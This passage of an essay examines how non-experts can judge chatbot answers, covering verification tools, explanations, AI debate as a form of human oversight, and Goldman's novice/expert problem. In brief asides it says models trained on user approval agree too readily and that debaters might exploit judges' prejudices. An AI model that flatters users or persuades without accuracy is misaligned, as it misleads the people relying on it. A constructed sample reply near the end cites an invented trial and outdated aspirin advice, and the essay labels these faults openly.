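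The problem may be shrinking. Robert reports that Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He largely credits better models and tools. The latest figures may rise as he finds more decisions, and the remaining errors may be harder to catch. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court as saying in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. If models invent fewer cases but still misdescribe real ones, checking that a case exists will catch a smaller share of their mistakes.

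### When checking takes one click

Most people who use chatbots seem to know the answers can be wrong. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 82% of users had heard of hallucinations. But the same paper cites one international study in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, and another in which fewer than a third of users regularly checked it. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors*, say researchers often confuse scepticism, verification and reliance. A user can suspect an answer is wrong, fail to check it and follow it anyway.

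*Chat but Verify*, by Liao and Sundar, tested whether people would check a chatbot's answers if it took only a click. McVerry (2026) describes the experiment in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. The 477 participants thought they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each sent it one question from a prepared list and received false information, such as the claim that ginger could be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Some participants got a conversational version, which made small talk, remembered details and typed out its replies gradually, according to Digital Trends' *AI chatbots can mislead you*. Others got instant, impersonal replies. People found the false information more credible when it came from the conversational version.

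The researchers also varied the help that participants had with checking. One group saw only a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Two groups had a button that showed whether evidence supported the claim, which one group had to click and the other could ignore. A fourth group had neither the icon nor the button. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button. About half of those who had the choice clicked it ("nearly half" according to McVerry, "exactly half" according to Digital Trends).

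People who chose to click may already have been more suspicious, so their lower trust can't all be attributed to what they found. The group that had to click is better evidence of the effect of checking. Because all the claims were false, the experiment can't show whether checking would have raised people's trust in true ones. Participants had no personal reason to care about the answer, which may have made them less willing to click, but a real check usually takes much longer than clicking a button, so fewer people might bother.

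One way around this is to do the check for users and give them the result. For an experiment with true and false academic summaries, Zhang and colleagues designed a panel that shows what they call "provenance density", with the number of verified claims (such as "5/5") and the names of sources. The table gives the 81 participants' average ratings, where 10 means completely factual.

| Shown beside the text | True summaries | False summaries |
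|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.78 | 6.28 |
| "Made with AI" label | 6.70 | 5.04 |
| Provenance panel | 8.08 | 3.93 |

The panel made a large difference, but the researchers had set it to be correct every time, and they describe the result as an upper bound on what such a display can do. The choice of topics may also have affected this comparison, because every false summary shown with the panel was about matcha.

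Zhang and colleagues separately tested a program that calculates the score automatically. It splits an answer into claims, searches the web for each one and computes

$$D=(1-P)\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{1}{5}\sum_{c}\Bigl(\sum_{s}w_{s,c}\Bigr)^{1.2}\right)$$

Here *w*<sub>s,c</sub> is the support that source *s* gives claim *c*, based on how trustworthy the website is and how many of the claim's capitalised words appear in the search result. Tanh keeps the score below 1. *P* is the share of contradictory pairs among five answers to the same question, so a model that contradicts itself gets a lower score.

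The formula has two weaknesses. A page that refutes a claim will usually mention the same names as the claim, so it can count as support. The score also adds up support without dividing by the number of claims, so it doesn't measure density, despite its name. If the repeated answers don't contradict each other, five claims that each have one fully matching, trusted source give a score of tanh(1), or 0.76. Adding five invented claims with no support leaves the score at 0.76.

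The full score was barely better than guessing at identifying hallucinations among 200 answers from GPT-4o mini, 41 of which another model had judged to be hallucinations. Its AUC was 0.535, where guessing gives 0.5. Web support alone scored 0.470, and contradictions between repeated answers scored 0.601. Three quarters of the questions came from a collection designed to draw out popular misconceptions, which many web pages repeat, so web support might be a better guide on ordinary questions. The panel in the experiment persuaded people because they believed its count of verified claims. If this program had supplied the count, they would have had little reason to believe it, but they could not have known that from the panel.

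## Explanations, critiques and debate as aids to judgement

When an answer has no source or calculation to check, a person can still ask the chatbot to explain it, criticise it, or argue both sides. The hope is that judging reasons takes less knowledge than finding the answer. For example, a juror who could not have investigated a crime may still spot a flaw in an alibi, and a patient who could not have diagnosed their own headache may notice that a diagnosis doesn't account for their stiff neck.

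If explanations help people judge an AI system's answers, people who see them should accept right answers more often and wrong answers less often. An explanation that makes people accept more of both has persuaded them without helping them judge, so researchers have to examine the two rates separately.

### What explanations do to right and wrong answers

Palod and colleagues measured both rates on problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited five groups of 25 high-school graduates, who knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. One group saw only the answers. The other four each saw the answers with one addition: the reasoning R1 wrote before answering, a summary of that reasoning, a justification written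 afterwards by a different model, or that second model's arguments for and against the answer. The last column is calculated from the two acceptance rates, using the earlier formula for yes-or-no decisions.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.531 |
| Justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.580 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.575 |
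| Case for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.604 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.605 |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that only the two-sided case really improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Summaries also raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements, so the seven-point gap between 54.2% and 46.9% is about one standard error and could easily be due to chance. No group was good at the task, and the best AUC is close to the roughly 0.59 that Steyvers and colleagues found for ordinary explanations of exam answers.

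Participants also said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the justifications, although a different model had produced the answers. When shown R1's own reasoning, they said yes only 56.5% of the time. When they found that reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and 56% of their judgements were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36%, and 67% of their judgements were correct. Confusion was therefore a slightly useful warning that an answer was wrong, perhaps because R1's reasoning is harder to follow on problems it gets wrong, but feeling that they understood was not much use in judging whether an answer was right.

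*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment that separated the effect of explanations from that of sources. The 308 participants each answered eight hard factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta answered half of the questions correctly. The researchers had prepared its replies with ChatGPT and the search tool Perplexity, and each reply came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

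| Shown with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.445 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 0.477 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.526 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.515 |

Two of these values are below 0.5 because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answers tended to look more plausible. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, but adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the reduction for wrong answers.

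The sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked chose the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. More careful people may be more likely to click, so the links may not explain all of that difference. People who clicked still went along with the wrong answer 63% of the time, even though the pages were real and mostly accurate. A chatbot that cites irrelevant or invented pages would presumably help less.

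Explanations can also expose a mistake by contradicting themselves. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers did so. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. A reader could spot this contradiction with rough division and no knowledge of geography. Even so, people accepted 70% of the answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. Kim and colleagues did not plant the contradictions, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

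### Answering before seeing the advice

Another way to help is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI system's advice, so that they have something to compare it with. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos studied this and other designs that push people to think before they accept an AI system's recommendation. They found that these designs, which they called cognitive forcing functions, could reduce overreliance. The study predates ChatGPT, and its findings may not hold for chatbots, which can argue with the answer a person has just given.

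Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, had 192 people state a probability for each of two answers before they discussed the question with GPT-3.5. The questions covered law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the model was right most of the time, and its first choice was right on three questions in four. The conversation raised the average probability they gave to the model's choice from about 53% to 81%. They moved towards its wrong choices too, though less than towards its right ones. They were right 71% of the time, less than the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's choice. Because everyone answered first, the experiment can't show whether answering first helped, but it does show that answering first didn't stop people from deferring to the model.

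Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. They were more accurate than the rest on questions where the model's choice was wrong, though the researchers had not planned that comparison. Overall, their accuracy was not significantly higher (73% compared with 69%), and the probabilities they gave were less accurate. Reading arguments for both sides made them less sure of the model, which is a disadvantage when the model is usually right.

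In their other experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people much more time. They hired 106 freelancers to judge GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, spending about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half the freelancers also got a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written as a kind of critique of its own answer. For a translation into Lojban, it suggested looking up the exact meaning of the two verbs that distinguished the options. Experts judged that every list for a question GPT-4 had got wrong contained at least one useful suggestion. Even so, people with the lists were right 73% of the time and people without them 74%, while GPT-4 had been right 75% of the time. After their research, both groups were more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones.

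These results are less encouraging than those of a 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people using a language model did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the study's data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. They suspect that participants often answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy is sensible but depends on people knowing things the model doesn't, so it can't help a non-expert.

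### How a debate works

In the experiments described so far, the critique was a list or a paragraph that nobody had to answer. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a more demanding setup, in which two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do.

In a typical experiment, researchers take a question with two possible answers and assign two copies of a model to argue for different ones. Both copies write an opening argument at the same time. Each then reads the other's argument and replies, usually until both have spoken three times. The judge reads the exchange and picks an answer. In some experiments the question is about a long text that only the debaters can see, so the judge has to rely on the parts they choose to quote.

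Debate is meant to give each model a reason to point out what the other got wrong or left out. Suppose one model says that the student in the cinema has a migraine, citing the pain and the sensitivity to light. Its opponent can reply that a migraine usually builds up gradually, whereas this headache was at its worst almost at once. A judge with no medical training now knows that the timing matters. Irving and his co-authors expected that it would be harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

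Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer and the judge can question it. The assigned answer is wrong half the time. This is a harsher test than everyday use, because a chatbot normally defends its own answer, which is right more than half the time on most subjects.

### What human judges have done

Early results with people were mixed. Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about a text they had not fully read. Longer debates did better, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate beat a single adviser when only the debaters could see the text, and Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates helped human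 judges substantially in the same kind of setting.

People often come to a chatbot with existing beliefs, unlike a judge who has never seen a text and so has no opinion about it. Two newer studies therefore recorded what people thought before and after.

| Study and type of help | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
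| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge whether statements about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptical. GPT-4o acted as the debaters in some sessions and as a single adviser in others. It had scientific references to cite, and the judges could ask questions. Their judgements were about ten percentage points more accurate after a debate than after a session with the adviser. The advantage was 15 points for people with mainstream views and about five for sceptics, though the result for sceptics was not statistically significant.

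Answering first also gave people little protection against the single adviser. In 140 sessions, the adviser argued for the wrong answer after the person had given the right one, and in about half of those the person abandoned the right answer. Across all sessions, people ended up agreeing with the adviser about 84% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. Their stated confidence was also less accurate after the single adviser than after debate, with Brier scores of 0.335 and 0.231 (lower is better). Stating 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than people did with the single adviser.

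Carro and colleagues used a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and topics that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. People who read a debate improved significantly, while those with a single adviser did not. The gain from debate looks larger than in the COVID-19 study, but the participants started below 50%, partly because the researchers had made sure that about half of them held a false belief about the topic. Random guessing after the debate would have raised their score to 50%, so about half of the gain could come from people merely losing confidence in a mistake. The percentages imply about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the adviser group, so the final difference of nine points could be due to chance. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them.

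Even a better result than these would not make debate a good reason to overrule a strong model. Suppose a chatbot is right with probability *r* on yes-or-no questions, and a judge who reads a debate picks the right side with probability *d*, whether or not the chatbot was right. When the judge decides against the chatbot, the chance that the chatbot was right after all is

$$\frac{r(1-d)}{r(1-d)+(1-r)d}$$

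If *r* is 90% and *d* is 70%, the chatbot is right 79% of the time when the judge disagrees with it. The user should therefore keep the chatbot's answer even when the debate has convinced them that it is wrong. Overruling it makes sense only when *d* is greater than *r*. The debate is still informative, because the chatbot is right 95% of the time when the judge agrees with it. Someone who can look up only some of the answers should start with the ones the judge rejected, which in this example are about a third of the answers and contain 70% of the errors.

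These figures have to come from people, because models are poor substitutes for them as judges. In the study by Carro and colleagues, debate lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, from 72% to 48% and raised that of GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90%. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that well-written explanations of electricity forecasts raised the confidence of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, acting as readers, but not their accuracy. This agrees with the experiments on people, but calls for the same caution because the readers were models.

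### Objections to debate

Debate rewards whoever convinces the judge, so a skilled debater might win with the wrong answer. Its defenders reply that when both sides are equally skilled, the one arguing for the truth has the advantage. Khan and colleagues found some support for this: making debaters more persuasive helped judges find the truth, whereas a stronger single adviser made judges less accurate. The studies by Rahman and Carro are also consistent with it, because the debaters were copies of the same model and people's judgements improved. But neither study gave the wrong side a more persuasive model, so they can't show what happens when skill is unequal. They also didn't use debaters trained to win over human judges, which might learn to exploit common prejudices instead of giving better reasons.

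Debate may also depend on the debaters having a text to quote. When one debater quotes a passage from a shared text, the other can quote the sentence that changes its meaning, and the judge can compare the two. There is no such text for questions like whether a business will fail or a headache is harmless. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that debate did not consistently help when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge to draw on, but the judges in that study were AI models. There is little evidence from human judges. The debaters in the COVID-19 study could cite scientific papers. Those in the study by Carro and colleagues had no hidden text, and people's judgements still improved, but only to 57.6% correct.

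Combining such weak judgements can make them more useful. When Carro and colleagues grouped their human judges and gave more weight to confident votes, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with one another added nothing. Individual answers were also more often right when the judge was confident. Among judges who had read a debate on the point they were judging, 61% of all answers were right, compared with 75% of those given with at least 85% confidence. Only about a quarter of answers met that standard, so a user who relied on it would leave most questions open.

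Votes and confidence don't help when the debaters share an error, which is probably more common with two copies of one model than with two different models. The experiments with people by Rahman and Carro used only copies. One side was also always right, because the researchers knew the true answer and assigned it to a debater. A user at home would most likely get the two candidate answers from the chatbot, and both could be wrong. For the participant with the bleeding brain, they would have been migraine and tension headache. A debate between those two could have been honest, well argued and easy to follow, but the participant would still have gone to lie down in a dark room because neither diagnosis was correct.

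## Whether a non-expert can judge an expert source

People who can't judge two diagnoses can still try to judge the doctors, by asking where each one trained, what other doctors think of them, or whose patients got better. Plato raised the problem in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a person can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave it its modern form in *Experts* (2001), which asks whether a novice can have good reason to trust one of two disagreeing apparent experts over the other without first becoming an expert. Chatbot users face this problem when two chatbots give different answers, or when a chatbot contradicts a doctor.

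Goldman was responding to John Hardwig, who had argued that laypeople trust experts blindly because they lack the experts' reasons. Goldman agrees that they usually lack those reasons, but he thinks they may have other reasons for believing that an expert's reasons are good. His argument depends on a distinction between esoteric statements, which a novice can't assess, and exoteric ones, which a novice can. The same statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. In 2000, hardly anyone could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone outside there will be able to tell.

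Applying any of this to chatbots assumes that they are enough like human witnesses. On the usual accounts, a witness has to know something and report it sincerely. Magnus (2025) argues in *On trusting chatbots* that chatbots can do neither because they have no beliefs in the usual sense, but he points out that readers still have to decide whether to believe what they write. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis from Virginia Tech, proposes treating AI systems as if they were human witnesses, much as scientists reason by analogy. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, hold that a system can be worth believing without understanding truth, provided it reliably gets things right. A user can therefore try Goldman's five kinds of evidence on a chatbot without first settling whether it knows or believes anything, but has to ask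 whether each kind still works.

### Arguments and conversational skill

An expert's argument can give a novice direct or indirect justification for believing its conclusion. The justification is direct when the novice can see that the premises are true and support the conclusion, which is rare because many of the premises take expertise to assess. It is indirect when the expert's performance suggests superior knowledge. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the novice may not know whether the answers are sound, but a good explanation for the difference is that the first expert knows more. Goldman adds that quick, smooth replies may also be a sign of knowledge, though a weak one, since coaching can produce them too.

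Indirect justification works only if people who know less tend to run out of answers. A chatbot can usually produce a rebuttal to any objection, so a rebuttal is weak evidence of what it knows. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects that even among people, well-prepared debaters will outshine genuine experts "every single time", unless the experts are skilled debaters too. When two copies of one model debate, the winner can't know more than the loser, because both have the same knowledge.

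Direct justification works better, at least for catching mistakes. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis in the philosophy of science, it said in one reply that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader can see that two of those names are wrong without knowing what the thesis is. But most premises in medical or legal advice are harder to check.

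### Agreement among sources

A novice can also ask what other experts think. Goldman uses Bayes' theorem to show when this helps. Let *H* be a claim, and let *X* and *Y* stand for two experts' each believing it. Learning that both believe it multiplies the odds that it is true by

$$\frac{P(X\mid H)}{P(X\mid \text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X,H)}{P(Y\mid X,\text{not }H)}$$

The first fraction is the value of the first expert's opinion, and the second is what the other expert adds. If the second expert is a disciple who believes whatever the first one does, the second fraction is 1 and the disciple adds nothing. Someone who agrees with the first expert only 80% of the time also adds nothing if they agree equally often when the first expert is right and when he or she is wrong.

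Suppose a novice thinks a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and the first source makes such claims 80% of the time when they are true and 20% of the time when they are false.

| Second source that agrees | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Agrees equally often whether the first is right or wrong | 80% |
| Agrees 95% of the time when the first is right, 60% when it is wrong | 86% |
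| Equally good and fully independent | 94% |

Chatbots trained on much of the same text probably belong between the second row and the last two, depending on the question. Different models sometimes make different mistakes, as they did about Monica's car, so Magnus seems too pessimistic in thinking that someone who asks several chatbots is little better off than someone who asks one.

Levy notes that scientists have to depend on one another, and that a biologist may properly rely on evolutionary theory without having tested it. But only someone who knows a field well can tell whether its members depend on one another too much. With chatbots, even experts may struggle to tell, because developers don't disclose all the training data.

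However, one can measure the second fraction without knowing anything about the training, by asking both models questions with known answers and counting how often the second model repeats the first one's mistakes. This takes many questions, since a model that is wrong 5% of the time makes only about 50 mistakes in a thousand. Few users could run a test that large, though a testing organisation could.

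### Test scores as credentials

Goldman treats a credential as another form of agreement. Established experts award a degree when they are satisfied that someone has mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is a test score, and developers often announce that a model has passed a professional exam.

Passing an exam is weaker evidence of a model's competence than of a person's, because a model may define a concept correctly and then misapply it. A medical degree also involves supervised work with patients, not only exams. That matters because, as the Oxford study found, a model can do well on exam questions and still be of little help to its users.

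Scores can also be hard to interpret. Someone who doesn't know how a benchmark calculates its hallucination rate might choose a chatbot only for its low rate and end up with one that declines nearly every question.

A test score can still be better than a human credential in one respect. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes's 1994 critique of the mental health profession, which argued that its members had plenty of credentials but doubtful scientific evidence for their expertise. A score at least measures how many answers were right on a particular set of questions, so it would be a good credential for someone whose questions resembled those in the test.

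### Interests and biases

If one expert has a reason to mislead and the other doesn't, a novice with no other evidence should trust the second. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. Of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This difference is a reason to prefer the nonprofit's report when two reports conflict, though it doesn't prove that the companies' reports were wrong, since companies may have paid for studies of their more promising drugs.

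A chatbot's developer gains when people enjoy using the chatbot and come back, but rarely gains from one answer about a headache rather than another. Training a model on users' approval can make it agree with them too readily. This bias varies from user to user, and it is hard to notice because users don't see one another's conversations.

Knowing this doesn't help much in choosing between chatbots, because most of their developers want the same thing. Goldman warns that a bias shared by a whole field is especially hard for novices to detect and makes agreement within the field less valuable. Users can still take precautions where the bias is most likely to matter, such as not revealing which answer they hope for and looking elsewhere for advice about the developer's own products.

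### A track record that may not carry over

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Novices can't evaluate an astronomer's predictions when they are made, but anyone can check them later. Likewise, someone who knows nothing about engines can see that a car runs again after a mechanic has worked on it. Such successes are often unlikely to be luck. For example, a doctor who prescribes a medicine that works has picked it from tens of thousands.

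Chatbots, like human experts, build up track records when a program they wrote runs or a repair they suggested works. But a success may show less than it seems to. Levy points out that new brake pads that work well are evidence that a mechanic can fit brake pads, not that the old ones needed replacing. Medical advice is even harder to judge by its results. Goldman's condition is that the treated patient should recover faster than an untreated one, and nobody can observe that in a single case.

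A novice also has to decide whether a source's track record applies to new questions. Magnus describes a common method, which he calls calibration, in which you check a source on the part of a subject you know and, if it does well, trust it on the rest. This makes sense with a human expert, because it would be a coincidence if their knowledge ran out where yours does. It is riskier with a chatbot. ChatGPT answered Magnus's questions about the "argument from inductive risk", a much-discussed topic, fairly well, but its answers about the closely related James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a name only a handful of papers use, were often terrible. If chatbots are generally better on subjects that people write about a lot, their reliability may well run out near where an ordinary user's knowledge does.

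The record may also describe a model that no longer exists. Magnus calls chatbots "moving targets", because developers can change them between conversations, even without announcing a new version. If a chatbot stops giving an answer that people have ridiculed, it may have improved in general, or its developer may have fixed only that answer.

Goldman argues that when experts with good records train other people, the trainees probably have similar abilities. A new model from the same developer is a little like a trainee, which gives users some reason to trust it. But even a small chance that the new model is worse can greatly raise the expected error rate. Suppose a user has good evidence that a chatbot is wrong on 2% of their questions. The developer replaces it with a version that has a 90% chance of being just as good and a 10% chance of being wrong on 20% of those questions. The expected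 error rate is then 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%, nearly twice the old one.

### Whether the usual methods fit chatbots at all

Magnus concludes that most of the methods people use to judge what they read online fail with chatbots. Besides calibration and comparing sources, he considers a source's authority, its style and the plausibility of what it says. Style is little help because fluency is a poor sign of a model's accuracy. Checking plausibility can expose ridiculous answers, but it can't support sensible-looking ones, because a chatbot may present a guess the same way it presents a fact.

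In his argument against authority, Magnus also holds that a chatbot has a model of what people write but no independent model of the world, so it can't care whether its statements are true. He considers an objection based on Othello-GPT, a language model that researchers trained only on records of Othello games. They found compelling evidence that it represented the state of the board internally. Magnus replies that a general chatbot learns about the game alongside everything else people have written, including criticism of Shakespeare's *Othello*, and that any of this might influence its next move.

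This reply gives a reason to expect mistakes but not an estimate of how many. Magnus also argues that a single reliability figure for a chatbot makes no sense, because its error rate varies with the version, the topic and the wording of the question. That is right about a figure meant to cover everything a chatbot says, but one can still measure a particular version's error rate on a stated range of questions.

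Some of Magnus's other points are dated. The journal received his paper in November 2023 and accepted it in June 2024, and his example comes from ChatGPT 3.5. He says chatbots give no warning when they are guessing, but some current models decline to answer many of the questions they would otherwise get wrong. He also asks why anyone who plans to consult other sources should consult a chatbot. One answer is that checking a suggestion is often easier than thinking of it, as when a chatbot names a disease that the user can then look up. Magnus says his survey is not decisive, since there may be other methods and people can combine methods. His points about style and calibration seem most likely to last, because they don't depend on how good the models of 2023 were.

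### The expertise needed to judge expertise

Levy doubts that Goldman's criteria work as Goldman intends, even when the experts are human. He says a novice who uses them is like an epistemic trespasser, an expert who judges questions in a field outside their own. For example, a specialist in the evolution of viruses is not usually competent to judge whether the benefits of a lockdown outweighed its costs. If experts are unreliable outside their own fields, novices should be at least as unreliable when they try to decide whether climate scientists are independent enough or whether funding has corrupted them.

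He thinks the criteria are least useful when people most need them. When a criterion settles a question easily, people have usually applied it already and the dispute is over. In long-running disputes, both sides have credentials and each accuses the other of bias. Some participants also work to make the evidence hard to interpret. The tobacco industry paid for a good deal of genuine research, partly to draw attention to rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking.

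Levy agrees that people use these criteria, but he says they use them to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust the people universities certify, but a person who trusts an unreliable institution can check credentials just as carefully and end up misinformed. *Non experts* (Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo, 2023) offers some support for the claim that people already use the criteria. It cites a review in which Hugo Mercier found that people judge messages by their plausibility, the source's past performance, the majority view and the source's incentives, among other things. This is close to Goldman's list, although Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo note that nobody has systematically studied how novices choose which experts to trust.

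The same objection applies to choosing a chatbot. A user who picks the top model on a leaderboard is trusting whoever publishes the leaderboard. To judge whether that trust is deserved, the user needs enough expertise to assess whether the questions were sound, whether the models could have seen them in training, and how the scoring treats refusals.

### Choosing on partial evidence

One reply to Levy is that evidence can be useful without being conclusive. Elizabeth Anderson argued in 2011 that laypeople with internet access and basic research skills can reliably judge whom to believe on climate change. As Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo explain, she thought they could discover, for instance, that those who deny human-caused warming avoid peer review. Levy's hardest cases are also disputes that have lasted because they are difficult, unlike many of the questions people ask chatbots.

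Suppose two chatbots give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, and the user has a sign that points to the right one 60% of the time. If the user has to pick one, the sign is worth using. If they can also do nothing, acting on the sign is justified only when the harm from a mistake is less than one and a half times the benefit of a right answer. Following the majority of three such signs would be right about 65% of the time if the signs were independent, but still only 60% if all three came from the same company's advertising.

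This reply works only if the signs do better than chance, and Levy gives reasons to think that some don't. When someone has designed an argument to sound convincing, a novice who goes by how well each side argues may pick the wrong side more than half the time. Few chatbots are built to deceive their users, but a model rewarded for sounding right could have a similar effect. Conversational skill is therefore a worse basis for choosing than a test on relevant questions, though it is much easier to observe.

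### Leaving the judging to institutions

Levy proposes improving the conditions in which people trust, so that the signs they already go by match reliability better. He compares this to how governments, trade associations and stock exchanges developed ways to vouch for goods and people's credit when towns grew and buyers could no longer rely on knowing the seller. Similar measures for information might give more reliable news sources a wider reach, or make genuine experts easier to find than charlatans. Magnus describes something similar in the history of Wikipedia. People partly just got used to it, but its editors also adopted policies that made it harder to add misinformation.

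Institutions can test chatbots more thoroughly than they can test people. They can ask every new version of a model thousands of questions and share the results with everyone who uses it, whereas they can't question a doctor that extensively each time the doctor learns something new. If a model answered 3,000 questions in a row correctly, an institution could be 95% confident that its error rate on questions of the same kind was below about 0.1%, a far lower limit than a user's own short test can establish. Someone would have to test the version that people use and repeat the test whenever the developer changed it.

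Marchal and colleagues propose a framework in which trust in AI systems should depend on demonstrated competence, on whether people can test a system's claims and show them to be false, and on good intellectual conduct, supported by technical records of where information came from. They also want "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect people's abilities. All of them work at Google or Google DeepMind, which make chatbots, so by Goldman's fourth criterion it would be better if someone with no stake in chatbots decided what counts as competence.

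Users would still have to decide which institutions to trust, and Levy would say that this again depends on whether they already trust the right sources. He also warns that governments and companies with the power to certify reliability will be tempted to abuse it. But judging one testing organisation is less work than judging every answer, and other experts can examine its methods and publish their objections. If GPT-4o's modest score for choosing the right level of care had appeared beside the reply suggesting a migraine, the user would have had a good reason to phone a doctor before lying down, even though a published rating can't show which answers are wrong.

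## Which kinds of expertise detect failure

People can learn from a published rating how often a chatbot is wrong, but someone still has to read the answers and find the mistakes. Experts are the obvious choice, though a reader with one kind of expertise may easily catch some kinds of mistakes and miss others.

### Four kinds of expertise

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise. Contributory expertise is the ability to do a field's work, as a pharmacist or surgeon can. Interactional expertise is the ability to talk competently with the people who do the work, without being able to do it. Collins spent decades among physicists who search for gravitational waves. In one test, he answered technical questions well enough that most of the physicists who judged his answers couldn't tell them from a colleague's. A good health journalist may have this kind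 of expertise in medicine.

Two other kinds of expertise apply across subjects. Fact-checkers and auditors are good at checking sources and numbers, often through habits such as lateral reading. People who frequently use or build AI systems learn the mistakes those systems tend to make, such as inventing references or agreeing too readily.

### An answer with four faults

The following case is constructed to show what each kind of reader might notice. A healthy 67-year-old woman asks a chatbot whether she should start taking low-dose aspirin to prevent a first heart attack. She mentions that she swims every week and takes sertraline, a common antidepressant. The chatbot replies:

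> Yes, a daily low-dose aspirin is a sensible precaution at your age. In a trial of 12,000 older adults (Velling and Ostrander, 2019), it lowered the share who had a heart attack from 4% to 3%, a reduction of 50%. Take one 81 mg tablet a day with food.

The trial is invented. A fall from 4% to 3% is a reduction of 25%, not 50%. The advice is also out of date. Since 2022, the US Preventive Services Task Force, which issues guidance for American doctors, has recommended against starting aspirin for this purpose at 60 or older. The reply also doesn't warn her that taking aspirin with sertraline raises the risk of bleeding.

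The table shows what four readers would probably catch. It is a reasoned guess, not the result of an experiment.

| Fault | Pharmacist | Health journalist | Fact-checker | Experienced chatbot user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented trial | If they look it up | If they look it up | Yes | Likely to suspect it |
| Contradictory figures | If they do the sum | If they do the sum | Yes | If they do the sum |
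| Outdated advice | Yes | Probably | If they search for current guidance | If they search for current guidance |
| Missing warning | Yes | Perhaps | Unlikely | Unlikely |

The pharmacist is the only one likely to catch both medical faults, but may reject the advice without looking up the trial. The journalist may remember the change in the guidance because newspapers covered it, but is less likely to know that the two drugs interact.

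The missing warning is the hardest fault to find without medical knowledge. A false sentence gives a reader something to look up and may remind them of what they know, but an omission does neither. The fact-checker could check every sentence in the reply and still not think of bleeding. An attentive reader might notice that the reply doesn't address the swimming or the sertraline, but they would need some knowledge of medicines to see that only the sertraline matters.

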